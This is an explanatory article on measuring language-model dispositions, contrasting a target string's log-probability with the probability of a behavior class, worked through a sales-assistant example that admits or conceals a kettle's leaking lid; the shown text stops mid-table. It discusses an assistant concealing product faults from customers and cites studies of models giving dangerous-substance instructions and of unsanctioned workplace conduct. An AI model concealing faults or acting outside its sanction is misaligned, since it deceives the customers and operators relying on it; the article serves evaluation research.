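# String log-probability versus semantic behavior in measuring model dispositions

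## What is measured when a model is scored on one string

A language model's disposition, or propensity, is its tendency to behave in a certain way in a given kind of situation, such as flattering someone or admitting a mistake. Researchers often measure a disposition by choosing one sentence that expresses the behavior, called the target string, and computing the probability that the model produces it after a given prompt. The logarithm of that probability is the string log-probability. It takes little compute and can be calculated even for behavior that the model almost never shows. But it covers only one wording, and people who care about a behavior rarely care how the model words it.

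### From tokens to the probability of a sentence

A language model handles text as tokens: words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For any text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the software draws the next token from them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, write the probability of token $i$, with logit $z_i$, as

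$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a setting that makes the draw more predictable when it is low and more varied when it is high. Log-probabilities refer to $T=1$. A product that runs at some other temperature will therefore produce a given reply more or less often than its log-probability suggests.

To write a whole reply, the software repeats the draw, adding each new token to the text before computing the next set of probabilities. The probability of a complete reply follows by multiplication, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. For a prompt $x$ and a reply made of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$,

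$$p(y_1\dots y_n\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}p(y_k\mid x,\,y_1\dots y_{k-1})$$

Suppose a shop uses a language model as its sales assistant. The prompt includes a kettle's data sheet, which says that the lid leaks, and a customer asks whether the kettle has any problems. The target string is "Yes, the lid leaks." Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 as the first token, then 0.80 to the comma, 0.50 to "the", 0.60 to "lid", 0.70 to "leaks" and 0.90 to the full stop. The product is about 0.045, so roughly one reply in 22 would open with this sentence. Some of those replies would continue, perhaps with "But only if you overfill it." To get the probability that the sentence is the entire reply, a researcher must also multiply by the probability that the model stops there. If that is 0.40, the result is about 0.018.

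Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The natural logarithms of the six probabilities add up to −3.09, which is the string log-probability of the opening sentence. Using logarithms also avoids a numerical problem with long strings. Fifty tokens at one half each already give a probability near $10^{-15}$, and for long texts the product becomes so small that a computer rounds it to zero. Equal differences in log-probability correspond to equal ratios of probability, so a fall of 2.3 in log-probability is a tenfold fall in probability, whether the probability started at one half or at one in a billion.

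### Dispositions, behavior classes and judges

A disposition differs from a capability, which is what a model is able to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) treats propensities as systematic tendencies and points out that they can do harm by being too strong or too weak, whereas more skill helps or at worst makes no difference. In one of its examples, a system that can count money but likes red must pick the pot holding more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference is enough.

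The kettle prompt includes the data sheet because, without it, the model might leave out the leak only because it had no information about the lid. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues took the same precaution by writing multiple-choice questions so easy that ability would not decide the answer. They fault many existing tests for confusing ability with disposition, and for asking models what they would do instead of putting them in a situation with something at stake.

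Even with the facts supplied, the assistant can admit or conceal the fault in a great many ways:

| Replies that admit the fault | Replies that conceal it |
|---|---|
| "Yes, the lid leaks." | "No, it has no known problems." |
| "Some water escapes around the lid when you pour." | "Not that I'm aware of." |
| "I should mention that the lid isn't watertight." | "It's one of our most reliable kettles." |
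| "The main complaint is a drip from the lid." | "Nothing to worry about, it works perfectly." |

Each entry is a surface form, one particular wording of a meaning. The left-hand replies and every other reply that tells the customer about the leak form a behavior class. The total probability of that class is the behavior probability, the chance that a reply sampled in response to the query shows the behavior. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the elicitation probability of the query.

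A judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, decides which replies belong to the class. Fixed rules are easy to apply but brittle. A rule that searches for the word "leaks" would miss three of the four admissions in the table and would accept "It never leaks." Model judges handle paraphrase better but need careful instructions. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, a project of the UK AI Security Institute, used model judges to detect unsanctioned conduct in 11 simulated settings, most of them workplaces. They gave each judge an explicit description of the act to look for, such as suppressing a particular message, rather than a general account of misconduct. They then compared the judges' verdicts with their own and clarified the instructions until misclassifications were rare. Some replies are hard to classify whatever the instructions. "Many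 customers prefer the steel model" might count as a hint or as an evasion, and the measured disposition will depend on which the researcher chooses.

### The measurements in use

Jones and colleagues compared three common measurements in a study of whether models would give instructions for making dangerous substances. The simplest is the probability that the model produces a particular full sentence, chosen in advance, that contains the harmful information. For the sales assistant, the corresponding probability is the 0.045 computed above.

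Scoring a keyword gives larger probabilities. The researcher supplies the beginning of the sentence as if the model had already written it, then measures the probability of the one word that carries the information. After "Yes, the lid", the word "leaks" has a probability of 0.70. The supplied opening has already settled the doubtful part, which was whether the reply would begin with "Yes", so the high probability doesn't show that the assistant is candid. Jones and colleagues note that in their misuse setting, the keyword probability is relevant only if an attacker can also start the model's reply.

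Multiple-choice tests use option labels. The prompt lists two replies, "A. Yes, the lid leaks." and "B. No, it has no known problems.", and asks which one the assistant should send. In first-token scoring, the researcher then compares the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. If "A" gets 0.48 and "B" gets 0.32, researchers often ignore everything else the model might have written and report 60 percent for candor. This appears to remove the problem of wording, because each choice now has a single token, but it also changes the task from writing a reply to picking one.

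The remaining approach is to sample multiple replies to the same prompt, have a judge classify each one, and report the fraction in the behavior class. Jones and colleagues regard this as closer to what they want to know, but it takes a lot of compute if done naively. Their basic version still depended on wording, because the judge checked for the keyword anywhere in the reply. A later part of the study used a broader test of correctness.

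Järviniemi and colleagues argue for comparing sampled fractions as odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A rise from 1 to 5 percent and a rise from 50 to 54 percent are both four points, but the first makes the behavior five times as common, while the second makes it barely more common. Going from 1 to 2 percent roughly doubles the odds, as does going from 33 to 50 percent or from 96 to 98 percent. For rare behavior, the logarithm of the odds is almost the same as the logarithm of the probability, so researchers who use log-probabilities are already close to the scale that Järviniemi and colleagues recommend.

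### Why researchers like string log-probability

Scoring a fixed string is faster than sampling a reply and judging it. To sample a reply, the model must run once for every token, because each token depends on the ones before it. When the string is fixed in advance, the model can process all of it in a single pass and return the probability of every token. The output also doesn't need to be read by a person or scored by a judge.

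The score is also continuous. A single sampled reply either admits the leak or does not, while a log-probability can change by a hundredth. Chauvin and colleagues used this sensitivity to detect when a company had quietly altered a model behind its public interface. They repeatedly sent the prompt "x", asked for one token back, and compared the average log-probabilities. This could detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, which is one small adjustment of the model's weights by further training. Hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices would cost about 14 cents a year, against $146 and $332 for two methods that rely on the text of the replies. The same sensitivity is of some concern when measuring dispositions, because a number that changes after a single training step, on a prompt unrelated to the training, will often change when no behavior of interest has. It also changes slightly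 when the model stays the same. GPT-4.1 returned fluctuating values for identical requests over two weeks, because other users' requests and differences in hardware affect the computation.

Log-probabilities are most attractive for studying rare behavior, because they can distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) observes that samples containing no instance of a behavior cannot do this. Even if a behavior occurs once in ten thousand replies, a hundred samples will contain no instance of it 99 times out of 100. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned conduct in the first versions of their tests, and had to redesign the settings to elicit it before they could study it.

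This makes the measure well suited to fitting curves. Suppose the shop's supplier trains five versions of the assistant, from small to large, and the probability of the target string rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The string would almost certainly not appear in a hundred samples from each version. But its log-probability would rise from −13.8 to −9.2, and the supplier could fit a line to the five values to estimate the value for a sixth, larger model. Jones and colleagues extrapolated similarly, but across numbers of queries rather than model sizes, using a few hundred test queries to forecast the worst case among tens of thousands. In most of their experiments they used the full-sentence and keyword probabilities, because these let them check the forecasts efficiently. They conceded that the probability of one specific output may not reflect how likely the model is to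 give useful instructions.

### Which models expose token probabilities

Anyone who can download a model's weights can compute the log-probability it assigns to any string, which covers open-weight families such as Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral. Access through a company's API is more limited, where it exists at all. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an API that returns the log-probability of each token the model produces and of at most five alternatives at each position. This is often enough for option labels but poorly suited to scoring a target string, because the API gives only an upper bound for a token missing from the list. Chauvin and colleagues surveyed OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, and found that 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach returned log-probabilities, for between 5 and 20 tokens per position. These endpoints included every xAI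 model on offer and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series.

The newest commercial models show a trend toward less access to log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove requests for them unless the model's reasoning effort is set to "none". OpenAI's strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, does not offer that setting, and neither does GPT-6.1 Sol, but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do. Anthropic's interface for running software written for OpenAI's models on Claude ignores requests for log-probabilities and leaves the log-probability field empty, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*.

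In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Google's cloud platform. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the developer J_Kvt later found that they worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on the newer models. A reply on Google's forum confirmed that the 3.X models no longer return them, by design. Google also tells developers to remove prefilled model turns for Gemini 4, so they cannot supply the start of a reply and score the keyword that follows.

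Companies have a commercial reason to be cautious about sharing log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues cite earlier work that used them to recover proprietary details of a model, including the size of its internal representations. Outside researchers now study string log-probability mainly on open-weight and older models, and must sample replies from many of the strongest models instead. Developers can still measure string log-probability on their own models, and may well use it to decide whether a round of training worked.

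Suppose the shop retrains its assistant to sound warmer, and the log-probability of "Yes, the lid leaks." falls from −3.1 to −7.7, making that string about a hundred times less likely. The assistant may have started to conceal the fault, or it may now write "I should mention that the lid isn't watertight" and tell customers about the leak as often as before. Training could also raise the log-probability without making the assistant more candid, if the string gains probability only at the expense of other honest replies. A change in the log-probability alone therefore doesn't show whether the assistant discloses the leak more or less often.

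## How the probability of a string relates to the probability of a behavior

The fall in the shop's log-probability had two possible explanations: the assistant had become less candid, or it had changed its wording. A short product separates them. Let $s$ be the target string, taken as a complete reply, and let $B$ be the behavior class it belongs to, here all the replies that admit the leak. For a given prompt,

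$$P(s)=P(B)\,P(s\mid B)$$

because every reply that consists of $s$ is also a reply in $B$. The last factor is the wording share, the fraction of the behavior probability that falls on the target string. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log P(s)=\log P(B)+\log P(s\mid B)$$

Only the first term on the right describes the disposition. The second depends on phrasing, and scoring the string gives only their sum.

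### The string as a lower bound

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, define the probability of a meaning as the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The right answer therefore has a probability of 0.9, and the string "Paris" accounts for 0.5/0.9, or about 56%, of it. Someone who scored only "It's Paris" would get 0.4 and might conclude that the model is usually wrong. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) call this division of probability "surface form competition" in their paper of the same name. Because the probabilities of all strings sum to 1, raising the probability of "PC" as an answer lowers that of "computer" or some other string.

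The wording share cannot exceed 1, so the string probability $P(s)$ is a lower bound on the behavior probability $P(B)$. The bound is loose by a factor of one over the share. With a share of one in a thousand, for example, the behavior is a thousand times as likely as the string. A high string probability is therefore more informative about the behavior than a low one. If the assistant gives one concealing reply with probability 0.6, it conceals the leak at least 60 percent of the time, but if that probability is 0.0002, the true rate of concealment could be almost anything.

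Adding the probabilities of other complete replies in the class tightens the bound, but researchers rarely know every reply in the class, as *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) notes. The paper therefore bounds the effect of the missing synonyms instead of calculating it.

A nearly fixed meaning can still be worded in very many ways. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, drew 1,000 translations of each sentence from machine translation models. All 1,000 were different for 46.7 percent of English news sentences translated into German, and for 87.3 percent of sentences translated from Sinhala into English, a pair with little training data. Some samples were bad translations, so not all of the variety was in the wording. But a source sentence constrains its translation much more than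 a question about a kettle constrains the reply, so a single admission of the leak could easily have a wording share well below one in a thousand.

### A large fall in the string, a small fall in the behavior

Suppose that before retraining, the assistant admits the leak in 20 percent of its replies, and one admission in ten reads exactly "Yes, the lid leaks." After retraining, it admits the leak in 18 percent of replies, but it usually writes "I should mention that the lid isn't watertight", and only one admission in a thousand uses the target string.

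| | Behavior probability | Wording share | String probability | String log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| After | 0.18 | 0.001 | 0.00018 | −8.62 |
| Change in logarithm | −0.11 | −4.61 | | −4.71 |

The string has become 111 times less likely, a fall of 4.7 nats (the unit of the natural logarithm), while the probability of the behavior has fallen by a tenth. The wording share accounts for 98 percent of the change in the log-probability. A supplier that tracked only the string would conclude that retraining had almost eliminated candor.

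The string probability and the behavior probability can also move in opposite directions. If the behavior probability falls from 0.20 to 0.10 while the wording share rises from 0.10 to 0.40, the string probability doubles from 0.02 to 0.04 even though the assistant becomes half as likely to be candid. Experiments on unlearning and preference training, which later sections describe, have changed the wording share.

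A string's share of the probability of its meaning can change without any training. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a clinical example in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same thing. Their probabilities are 0.45 and 0.15 under one prompt, and 0.20 and 0.40 under a rewording that carries the same information. The probability of the urgent meaning stays at 0.60, but the log-probability of "urgent review" falls by 0.81 because its share drops from three quarters to one third. Dixon's numbers are illustrative, but the arithmetic applies to any comparison of one string across two prompts.

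Linguists have the same problem from the other side. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, wanted to know what a model has learned about grammar, and they treat the probability of a sentence as depending both on how likely its message is and on how likely the sentence is given that message. GPT-2, an early language model, gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", since people write about one moon far more often than about several. Hu and colleagues therefore defend the practice of comparing sentences that differ in grammar and share a message, so that the message cancels. To compare dispositions, a researcher needs the wording share to cancel, which requires two models, or two versions of one model, that distribute their admissions over wordings in the same way. (Their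 framework can't supply that share, because for simplicity it counts each choice of wording as a separate message.)

### When the target string is only an opening

The lower bound requires $s$ to be a whole reply. Multiplying only the probabilities of its tokens gives the prefix probability, which *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) defines as the total probability of all strings that begin with $s$. The prefix probability of "Yes, the lid leaks." was 0.045, while its probability as a complete reply was 0.018.

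A reply can continue past the target string in a way that reverses its meaning. Suppose the behavior is concealing the leak and the string is "No, it has no known problems", without a full stop. If the assistant opens 10 percent of its replies with these words, the string probability is 0.10. But if seven in ten of those replies continue with "apart from a drip around the lid", only 3 percent of all replies open with the string and conceal the leak. If other concealing replies add 2 percent, the behavior probability is 0.05, half the string probability, so the string probability is not a lower bound in this case.

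Bayes' rule gives a version of the identity that covers openings:

$$\log P(s)=\log P(B)+\log P(s\mid B)-\log P(B\mid s)$$

Here $P(s)$ is the prefix probability, and $P(B\mid s)$ is the chance that a reply with this opening shows the behavior. In the example, $0.05\times0.6/0.3=0.10$. When every reply with this opening shows the behavior, $P(B\mid s)$ is 1, the last term disappears, and the lower bound holds again. A researcher can estimate $P(B\mid s)$ by supplying the opening, sampling a few dozen continuations and judging them. This takes far fewer samples than waiting for a rare opening to occur on its own.

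Some researchers choose target strings that leave the model less room to retract the answer. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) describes a search for suffixes that, when added to a document, make a model give the document's planted answer even if it conflicts with what the model learned in training. A target consisting of the planted answer followed by "because" left room for a retraction, so the reported target ended with a full stop and the token that closes the model's turn. On Llama and Mistral, adding the turn-closing token made almost no difference (0.992 against 0.995, and 1.000 against 0.998), so a short answer with a full stop may work nearly as well as a complete reply as a target. Scores based on the opening of a reply are less reliable when replies are longer. On free-form prompts in the same study, the planted answer first appeared around the 22nd token, too late for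 such a score to capture it.

Adding the probabilities of several strings also counts some replies twice if one string is the opening of another. The probability that a reply opens with "Yes, the lid leaks." already includes the probability of "Yes, the lid leaks. But only if you overfill it." Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore assume that no answer in their sets is the beginning of another.

### Extrapolating to larger models

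The supplier that trained five versions of the assistant saw the string log-probability rise from −13.8 to −9.2, and might extend the line to a sixth. Because the identity holds for every version, it also holds for the slopes. With $N$ as the size of the model,

$$\frac{d\log P(s)}{d\log N}=\frac{d\log P(B)}{d\log N}+\frac{d\log P(s\mid B)}{d\log N}$$

The rise makes the string a hundred times more probable. If the wording share is the same in all five versions, the assistant has become a hundred times more likely to admit the leak. If larger versions tend to write shorter sentences, the probability of admitting the leak may be constant while the wording share grows a hundredfold. The probability of admitting the leak could even have fallen from 0.16 to 0.01 while the wording share rose from about six in a million to one in a hundred. All three cases give the same two endpoints and, if the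 changes are steady, the same straight line and the same forecast for the string in the sixth version.

Extrapolation is safe only if the wording share is stable, both among the models used to fit the line and in the model whose behavior the line is meant to predict. The share can be small. If it stays at one in a thousand, a tenfold rise in the string's probability means a tenfold rise in the behavior's, so the two have the same slope. To forecast the level of the behavior as well, the supplier has to estimate the share. It can do this by sampling replies from any version that admits the leak often enough, judging which replies admit it, and dividing the string probability by the fraction that do. Repeating this at two or three model sizes would also test whether the share is stable. This check requires a behavior common enough to sample, but researchers most want to use string probabilities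 when the behavior is too rare for that.

The same condition applies to forecasts across queries, like those of Jones and colleagues. The queries with the highest string probabilities may favor the chosen wording without favoring the behavior.

Some evidence bears on how stable the wording share is likely to be. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor of language models, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. Alignment tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, cut it by a factor of two to five overall and from 12 to 1.2 at the start of some replies. Over five tokens, 12 equally likely options per step would allow about 250,000 openings, and 1.2 would allow two or three. The branching factor covers all replies, not just those in one behavior class, so it doesn't give the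 wording share directly. But a change this large is bound to affect the share, raising it if the target string is among the few that remain likely and sharply lowering it if it isn't.

Model size had much less effect on the branching factor than alignment tuning in the Llama models that Yang and colleagues compared. A line fitted to raw models of several sizes is therefore better justified than one fitted to both raw models and finished assistants. But even a uniform training recipe may not guarantee a stable share. In the OLMo-2 family, training on example answers reduced the branching factor by 42.3 percent in the 7-billion-parameter model but by 14.9 percent in the 13-billion-parameter model. In the larger model, training on preferences between answers had more effect than training on example answers.

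A smooth trend in a string's log-probability is also weak evidence of how the probabilities of the alternatives are changing. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five families of models on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. On one science test, the correlation between training compute and the log-probability of the correct answer was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. That share fell to 40 percent when they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the listed answers. The probabilities of right and wrong answers tended to rise together, and for a given probability of the right answer, those of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. These were tests of capability, but a supplier measuring candor could also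 mistake a rise in one answer's probability for a change in behavior. "Yes, the lid leaks." may become more likely in larger models because short, direct sentences do, in which case "No, it has no known problems." will become more likely too.

### Long strings and length-averaged scores

If each token in a 20-token string has a probability of one half, the whole string has a probability of about one in a million, or a log-probability of −13.9. Such a string is unremarkable, because at each step the model was as likely to choose that token as all the others combined. As Kuhn and colleagues point out, the probability of a sequence shrinks exponentially with its length, so a tiny value may reflect only that the researcher chose a long sentence.

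Length also magnifies small changes in token probabilities. If retraining lowers each of the 20 probabilities from 0.50 to 0.45, the whole string becomes about eight times less likely. A slight shift in style throughout the sentence can therefore look like a large shift in disposition.

When researchers compare strings of different lengths, the raw log-probability often picks the shortest. A common remedy is to divide by the number of tokens or by the number of bytes, two options that *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces models' knowledge back to their training data, converts the average per token into a "normalized probability" and treats it as a measure of how strongly a model favors an answer:

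$$P_{\text{norm}}(s)=P(s)^{1/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens. Despite its name, this isn't the probability of the string. The 20-token reply scores 0.50. A two-token reply with 0.40 for each token scores only 0.40, yet its actual probability is 0.16, and the model produces it about 170,000 times as often. Nor can anyone add such scores to find the probability of a behavior. Ten different 20-token admissions that each score 0.50 would add up to 5. *MARS* (2024), which deals with estimating a model's uncertainty, likewise notes that length-normalized scores do not correspond to an actual probability distribution.

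Averaging also introduces biases. In the experiments of *Under the Influence* (2026), the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits "only" into two tokens but leaves "even" whole, so a normalized comparison would favor one word for reasons unrelated to grammar. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens removes this dependence on the tokenizer. In *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025), average log-probabilities rose by about 0.15 for every ten tokens after the 20th, which favors long replies.

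Length-averaging neither helps nor hurts when tracking one string through training. The string and the tokenizer stay the same, so the average is just the log-probability divided by a constant, and the wording share affects both in the same way. Kuhn and colleagues say that averaging has had empirical success but has little theoretical justification. It can help rank answers of unequal length, which is different from estimating how often a model does something.

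### How decoding changes the behavior

Decoding is the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into a reply, and different procedures can produce opposite behavior from the same model. For example, the assistant might have ten ways to admit the leak, each with a probability of 0.06, and one way to conceal it, with a probability of 0.40. Sampling would produce an admission 60 percent of the time, but a procedure that returns the most probable whole string would always produce the reply that conceals the leak.

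Finding that string exactly is intractable, and companies rarely try. Developers of translation systems commonly approximate it with beam search, which keeps several promising partial outputs as it generates. Eikema and Aziz found that the result can be very unrepresentative of the model's samples. In the language pairs with little training data, the beam-search translation appeared among 1,000 samples from the model for only 4.8 to 8.4 percent of test sentences.

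Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) points out that this need not produce the most probable whole string. In the kettle example, the result depends on where the wordings diverge. If all ten admissions begin with "Yes", that token has a probability of 0.60, so greedy decoding always produces an admission, using a string with a probability of 0.06. If they begin with ten different words, the first word of the concealment is the most probable, at 0.40, so greedy decoding always produces the concealment.

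A greedy test can therefore miss behavior that customers would see often. *Leak@k* (2025) notes that most evaluations of unlearning (training meant to remove particular knowledge or behavior from a model) still use greedy decoding. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) compared the greedy response to a harmful query with 1,024 sampled responses. In every model, the samples were significantly more toxic on average than the greedy response.

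The effect of temperature also depends on where the wordings diverge. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each token's probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the admissions share their first word, the odds at that step go from 60:40 to 36:16, and the assistant admits the leak 69 percent of the time. If they begin with ten different words, the rate drops to 18 percent. Squaring the probabilities of whole strings would give 18 percent in both cases. According to *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026), the methods differ because sharpening a whole string takes possible continuations into account, while applying temperature token by token ignores them. Raising the temperature doesn't guarantee more variety. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) constructed a two-token model in which, over part of the range, a higher temperature makes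 the output more predictable because it shifts probability toward a first token whose continuation is almost certain.

Many systems also truncate, discarding unlikely tokens before each draw. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. In the version of the example with ten different first words, it keeps the concealment and nine of the admissions. If the tenth admission is the target string, customers will never see it, even though its probability before truncation was about 6 percent (a log-probability of −2.8). The assistant still admits the leak 57 percent of the time.

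Yang and colleagues measured how much such settings affect accuracy on science and mathematics questions. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and removing the 0.9 truncation threshold lowered the accuracy of the raw Llama-3.1-8B from 54.0 to 37.0 percent. The assistant version of the same model fell from 63.0 to 50.5 percent, while the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct fell only from 78.5 to 75.9 percent.

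To estimate how often a deployed product will send the target string, a researcher has to apply the product's temperature and truncation at every token and multiply the adjusted probabilities. The identity and the lower bound also hold for the product if the behavior probability refers to replies sampled under the same settings.

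## Experiments that score fixed answers

Researchers encountered the wording-share problem early, in multiple-choice tests. They commonly score a language model on such a test by computing the probability of each listed answer after the question and counting the most probable one as the model's choice, without having the model write anything. If the right answer has a small wording share, a wrong answer can score higher, even though the model would usually express the right meaning if it wrote freely.

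### The whirlpool bath

Holtzman and colleagues, who named surface form competition, illustrated it with a question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge: "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. Only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but a model generating its own answer is far more likely to write "bathtub", which isn't on the list. The probability given to "bathtub" isn't counted towards "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" may score higher. Rewording the correct option can be enough to produce the error. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, OpenAI's GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A."

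Their correction divides the probability of an answer $s$ after the question $x$ by its probability after a neutral prompt $x_0$, which for CommonsenseQA was "? the answer is:".

$$\text{score}(s)=\frac{P(s\mid x)}{P(s\mid x_0)}$$

Suppose the question raises the probability of "bathtub" from 0.001 to 0.2, "whirlpool bath" from 0.00001 to 0.002, and "puddle" from 0.0005 to 0.005. "Puddle" then has a higher plain probability than "whirlpool bath". But the question has made both kinds of bath 200 times more probable and "puddle" only ten times more probable, so the corrected score ranks "whirlpool bath" above "puddle" and level with "bathtub".

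Splitting each probability into a behavior probability and a wording share shows why this works, and what it costs. With $B$ as the set of all answers that mean the same as $s$,

$$\frac{P(s\mid x)}{P(s\mid x_0)}=\frac{P(B\mid x)}{P(B\mid x_0)}\times\frac{P(s\mid B,x)}{P(s\mid B,x_0)}$$

If the wording share is the same after both prompts, the last factor is 1 and phrasing doesn't affect the score. The score then measures how many times more probable the question makes the meaning, not how probable the meaning is. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that this gives an artificially low score to an answer that suits many questions, so competition among questions for the same answer replaces competition among wordings for probability.

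A ratio score may be acceptable for picking one answer from a list, but it is a poor measure of how often a model does something. An assistant that conceals faults in 60 percent of its replies, whether a customer asks about them or just says hello, would score 1 for concealment. An assistant that conceals them in 4 percent of replies to a direct question and 1 percent of replies to a greeting would score 4.

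### A test that removes the competition

Holtzman and colleagues tested whether competition between wordings caused wrong answers by rearranging COPA, a test of cause and effect. One item begins "The bar closed because" and offers the endings "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" a higher probability, although bars usually close because of the hour. In the flipped version, each option comes first ("It was crowded so", "It was 3 AM so") and the researcher scores the same ending, "the bar closed", after both. Since there is only one string to score, no wording has an advantage. GPT-3 then gave that ending a higher probability after "It was 3 AM so".

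In the original layout, changing the time to 3:30 lowered the log-probability of the answer from about −16 to about −20, making it roughly 55 times less likely for a trivial difference in meaning. In the flipped layout, the log-probability of "the bar closed" was about −12 for both times.

This example is more convincing than the totals. Holtzman and colleagues report that plain probability does better on the flipped test than on the original, but it did so in only four of the eight models they tried, which ranged from GPT-2 with 125 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. One model scored the same on both tests, and three did worse on the flipped one, including the two largest. GPT-3 175B scored 85.2 percent on the original and 83.6 percent on the flipped version, while the neutral-prompt correction scored 89.2 percent on the original. They suggest that flipping makes the sentences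 less natural, which is plausible, but it means that the test changes two things at once. They also found that plain, length-averaged and corrected scores gave identical results on the flipped test. This had to happen whatever caused the original errors, because the scored string is the same for both options, so each method adjusts both scores by the same amount.

The correction did help on most of their 16 datasets. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-3 175B, in percent, on six of them.

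| Test | Plain probability | Average log-probability per token | Neutral-prompt correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| COPA | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

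The correction causes these losses because it removes the effect of how likely an answer is in general, which in both tests is some evidence of whether the answer is right. Many right answers in ARC-Easy are stock phrases, such as the one about ocean water that evaporates and condenses. GPT-2 generated the wrong endings in HellaSwag, and they are often strange whatever precedes them. With the same model and questions, changing the scoring method changed accuracy by up to 25 points, so these scores depend on the method as well as the model.

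### How much the competition can matter

An increase in accuracy after a correction doesn't prove that competition between wordings caused the errors, since the correction also removes the general popularity of each answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore looked for a way to measure the competition itself. For a question $x$ with listed answers $L$, they define it as the probability of all the unlisted synonyms of those answers:

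$$\text{SFC}(L,x)=\sum_{\ell\in L}\big[P(G_\ell\mid x)-P(\ell\mid x)\big]$$

where $G_\ell$ is the set of all strings that mean the same as $\ell$, including $\ell$ itself. The synonyms cannot have more probability than the listed answers leave over. Hence

$$0\le \text{SFC}(L,x)\le 1-\sum_{\ell\in L}P(\ell\mid x)$$

The bound also shows when competition cannot have changed the model's choice. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 remains for all other strings. Even if every one of them were a synonym for "puddle", the total for that answer would be 0.45, still below 0.55. In general, the other strings cannot change the choice if their combined probability is smaller than the gap between the top two answers. The sales assistant's multiple-choice result does not meet this condition. "A", the candid reply, has 0.48 and "B" has 0.32, so the leftover 0.20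 is larger than the gap of 0.16, and other ways of choosing "B" could in principle reverse the result.

The same arithmetic limits both the ranking and the probability of a meaning. The whirlpool bath and its synonyms must have a total probability between 0.55 and 0.65. When the listed answers together have only 2 percent of the probability, the range is 98 percentage points wide, and a researcher learns almost nothing from it.

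Wiegreffe and colleagues then tried to shrink the leftover probability by changing the prompt. They gave six models up to eight solved examples and used three formats: the question alone, the question with its answers listed in a sentence, and the question with lettered answers, with only the letter scored. With the question alone, competition could have affected at least 80 percent of answers for every model and test, and usually well over 90 percent. With lettered answers and two solved examples, they could rule out competition for at least 95.9 percent of questions in the three instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow instructions. Base models, which are trained only to predict the next token, improved nearly as much if they were large. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, they could rule out competition on at least 94.2 percent of questions.

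If competition had been the main cause of low accuracy, removing it should have raised accuracy in every case. The next table gives results on CommonsenseQA with one solved example. Guessing would score 20 percent. "Share on list" is the average total probability of the listed answers, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Share on list, question alone | Accuracy, question alone | Share on list, lettered answers | Accuracy, lettered answers |
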